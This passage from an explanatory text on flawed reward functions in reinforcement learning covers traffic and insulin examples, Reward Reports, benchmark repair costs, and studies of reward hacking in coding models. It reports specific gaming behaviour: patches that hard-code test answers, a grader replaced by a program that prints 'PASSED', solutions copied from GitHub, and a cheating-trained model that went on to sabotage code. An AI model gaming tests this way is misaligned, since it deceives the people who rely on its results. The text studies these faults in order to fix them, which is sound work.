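| Average speed | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average journey | 111 seconds | 124 seconds, counting ten minutes for the stopped car |

A designer who wrote both trajectories by hand would find this fault before training. One who only watched small agents would see ordinary merging.

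Pan and colleagues also measured how closely each faulty reward tracked the true one over 30 rollouts. The correlation was negative for this traffic reward, which would have been a warning. It was positive in the other cases, even for some rewards that agents went on to exploit, so a positive correlation is no reason to skip the later stages.

Finer control and longer training also affected the true reward, as network size did. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its faulty reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. In Riverraid, one faulty reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. With that faulty reward, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, but over longer training it rose at first and then dropped. A brief training run would have ended while both rewards were still rising.

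Whether some of the five falls count as falls depends on whose preferences define the true reward. In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured medical risk and the true one measured cost. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved. Many patients would call that an improvement. The traffic result doesn't have this problem, since no driver wants to be stuck waiting on the ramp.

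The networks were small by current standards, and the researchers chose the nine rewards, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The more useful finding is that the falls could be abrupt. If an agent's behaviour can change between one size and the next, good results at smaller sizes can't replace a test at the final size.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Their three detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent, on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. Each detector scored below 60 on at least one task. A large difference from a trusted agent is a reason to look at the rollouts, but the new agent may still have a problem even if the difference is small.

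Later results on language models are mixed. Zhang cites two studies from 2026 in which the problem grew. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models exploited scoring rubrics more as training went on, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gap they use to measure reward hacking widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. In Zhang's own experiments with small models and short programs, exploitation of weak tests didn't grow, even when training ran twice as long. But Rajan's stronger attacker found far more wrong patches that passed the same tests. A designer therefore can't assume that a fault will grow or that it will stay the size it was in the last test.

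### What to write down

Anyone repeating a check has to know exactly what the last run used. Of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

Each omission can hide a fault. In the corridor with a shelf, the reward ranked the outcomes correctly only for discount factors between about 0.904 and 0.998, so a reader who had only the reward formula couldn't tell whether the robot had the right incentives. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, though they haven't tested this. A complete description doesn't guarantee a sound reward. The reward in the one complete paper was among the seven that favoured a crash over staying parked, though the description let readers discover this without writing to the authors.

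A research paper describes a finished experiment, whereas a deployed system keeps changing. For deployed systems, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document that changes with the system. A Reward Report states:

- which kinds of feedback the system learns from
- which measures of performance the designers considered
- why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate
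- what would require them to revise the report, such as an evaluation after deployment

If a video app's agent is rewarded for watch time, the designers would have to explain in the report why they expect watch time to reflect what viewers want. They would also list findings that would make them reconsider, such as a survey in which people who watch more say they are less satisfied.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote mainly for people outside the company. They want trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to be able to see what a system optimises, and courts to be able to hear challenges to it. Their argument draws on antitrust, liability and administrative law. Testing whether writing such a report helps designers catch more faults would require comparisons like those Muslimani and colleagues ran for their alignment coefficient.

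A designer can apply the same idea on a small scale by logging each change. An entry for the corridor might read: "We raised the fall penalty from 5 to 10,930 because the limit is one fall in a thousand episodes. We reran stages 2 to 5. The robot stopped attempting deliveries, so training now starts with a penalty of 2 and raises it." If the final robot behaves badly, the log shows which penalty each earlier robot trained with and why the penalty changed.

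### Stated practice and outside checks

Outsiders see only what a company chooses to publish from its internal log. The teams that did the work reported both Xiaomi's rate of confirmed hacking, below 2 percent, and the 305 fixes to the Avalon-M1 environments. Such reports give enough detail for others to copy the work, but they don't show how many faults remain.

SWE-bench Pro V2 allows a better comparison, because its developers described their repairs and someone else then tested the result. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks in the original set, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Rajan then had a language model try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. It succeeded on 23 of them. One patch consisted of a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a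 security option, but rejected only the two inputs used in the tests.

The repair process helps explain why these weaknesses survived. One of its two audits involved running strong agents on every task and investigating their failures, so a wrong patch that passed would have gone unnoticed. The other involved comparing each task's instructions with its tests and looking for untested behaviour. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests they judged too weak instead of writing new tests, and any weakness that nobody flagged stayed in the set.

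Rajan used models to make all the final judgements about which patches were wrong, so the count of 23 could include mistakes. Each of the 23 now has an extra test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails, which at least confirms that the two behave differently.

### What repair costs

Dan and colleagues report that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the repair. That averages about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks repaired or discarded, which is probably too low. They link the hours to reviewing the 200 tasks flagged in the final two audits, which would be about two hours each. Another 340 tasks were edited in a later review.

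The money paid for judging whether tasks needed changes as well as for making them, and 43 of the 200 flagged tasks needed none. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task using only the new instruction. The rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards against instructions that leave out something the tests require.

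Some of the most valuable repairs needed no work on individual tasks. In an earlier round, one model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The original setup also ran the tests in the workspace the agent had just used. A scripted agent could replace the Python program there with one that printed "PASSED" and earn full marks without changing the code it was supposed to fix. Grading each patch in a fresh copy of the workspace prevented this on every task.

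Automated checks cost far less than engineers. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls for the execution checks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Probing the 873 SWE-smith trajectories cost $45.88, about five cents each. These prices exclude the researcher's time, and a person still has to settle the disputed cases, but the low cost makes it practical to run an attack first and send engineers only to the tasks that fail.

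Zhang found that faults can also be concentrated in few enough problems to make partial repair worthwhile. Zhang took 16 attempts at each of 250 short Python problems from an untrained model and measured how often a program passed the original tests but failed a larger set. This failure rate predicted well which problems would reward failing programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Eighteen of the 250 problems accounted for about half of these rewards. Some of the 18 were included because the larger test set was wrong, so a developer has to check both sets before repairing either.

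### How much harm a leaky test does

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on what faulty rewards do to a model, and two studies seem to give opposite answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that learns reward hacking can also begin to misbehave in other ways. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it then cooperated with malicious requests and attempted to sabotage code it was working on.

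Rajan cites a comparison by Zhang as evidence on whether leaky tests harm training. Two groups of models trained for 400 steps on the same problems from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises with about three tests each. One group earned reward by passing those tests, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang chose the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds.

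The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 problems held back from training, the models trained with the larger test set scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95 percent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the loss Zhang had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Two other small models gave similar results.

Training compares attempts within a group, which helps explain the small gap. A wrong program that passes gets the same signal as a correct one in its group, so training doesn't favour it over correct work. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every pass in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups that had any passes. The models made the same characteristic mistakes before training, which suggests that the weak tests mostly left existing errors uncorrected rather than introducing new ones.

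The two results are compatible partly because the studies measured different things, and a model could behave worse without losing any programming skill. Zhang tested whether models could still write correct programs and didn't test for sabotage or other misconduct.

The models also earned reward for different behaviour. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model cheated knowingly, which seems to have mattered. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct didn't follow. Zhang suggests the same explanation but notes that the MBPP experiment doesn't test it.

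Scale is another difference. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so they had little opportunity to find elaborate exploits. The 0.20-point gap may not hold for larger models, or even for other kinds of error at the same scale. In a 2026 study that Zhang cites, Egashira and colleagues added consistent grading errors to arithmetic tasks. Training levelled off early or collapsed, depending on the pattern of the errors. Rajan cites another 2026 project, Arctic-SWE, which reported better training results after strengthening the tests in several sets of coding tasks.

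A weak test that is harmless with one model can be dangerous with a stronger one. A small model may pass it by accident with incorrect code, while a stronger model may recognise the test and write code just to satisfy it, as happened with some of the patches in Rajan's audits. A developer with a limited budget should therefore start with faults that a capable model could exploit on purpose, such as an answer the agent can read or a grader it can edit. Tests that only let some accidental errors through can wait, provided the developer measures progress on separate problems with better tests.
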